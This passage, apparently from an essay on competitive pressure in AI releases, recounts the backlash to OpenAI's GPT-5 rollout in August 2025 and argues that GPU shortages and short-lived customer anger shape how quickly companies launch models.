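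Customers don't always punish haste for long, which weakens another deterrent, damage to the brand. When OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that it restored paying subscribers' access to GPT-4o within about a day. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout", Futurism reports. But he also said that developers' use of OpenAI's models had doubled in 48 hours and that ChatGPT was setting a new record for users every day.

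Altman added that OpenAI was out of GPUs, the chips that run its models. Such a shortage can slow a launch even when competition is strong, as it did with GPT-4.5. It can also make a company more willing to delay, since a company that can't serve more customers loses fewer sales by making them wait.
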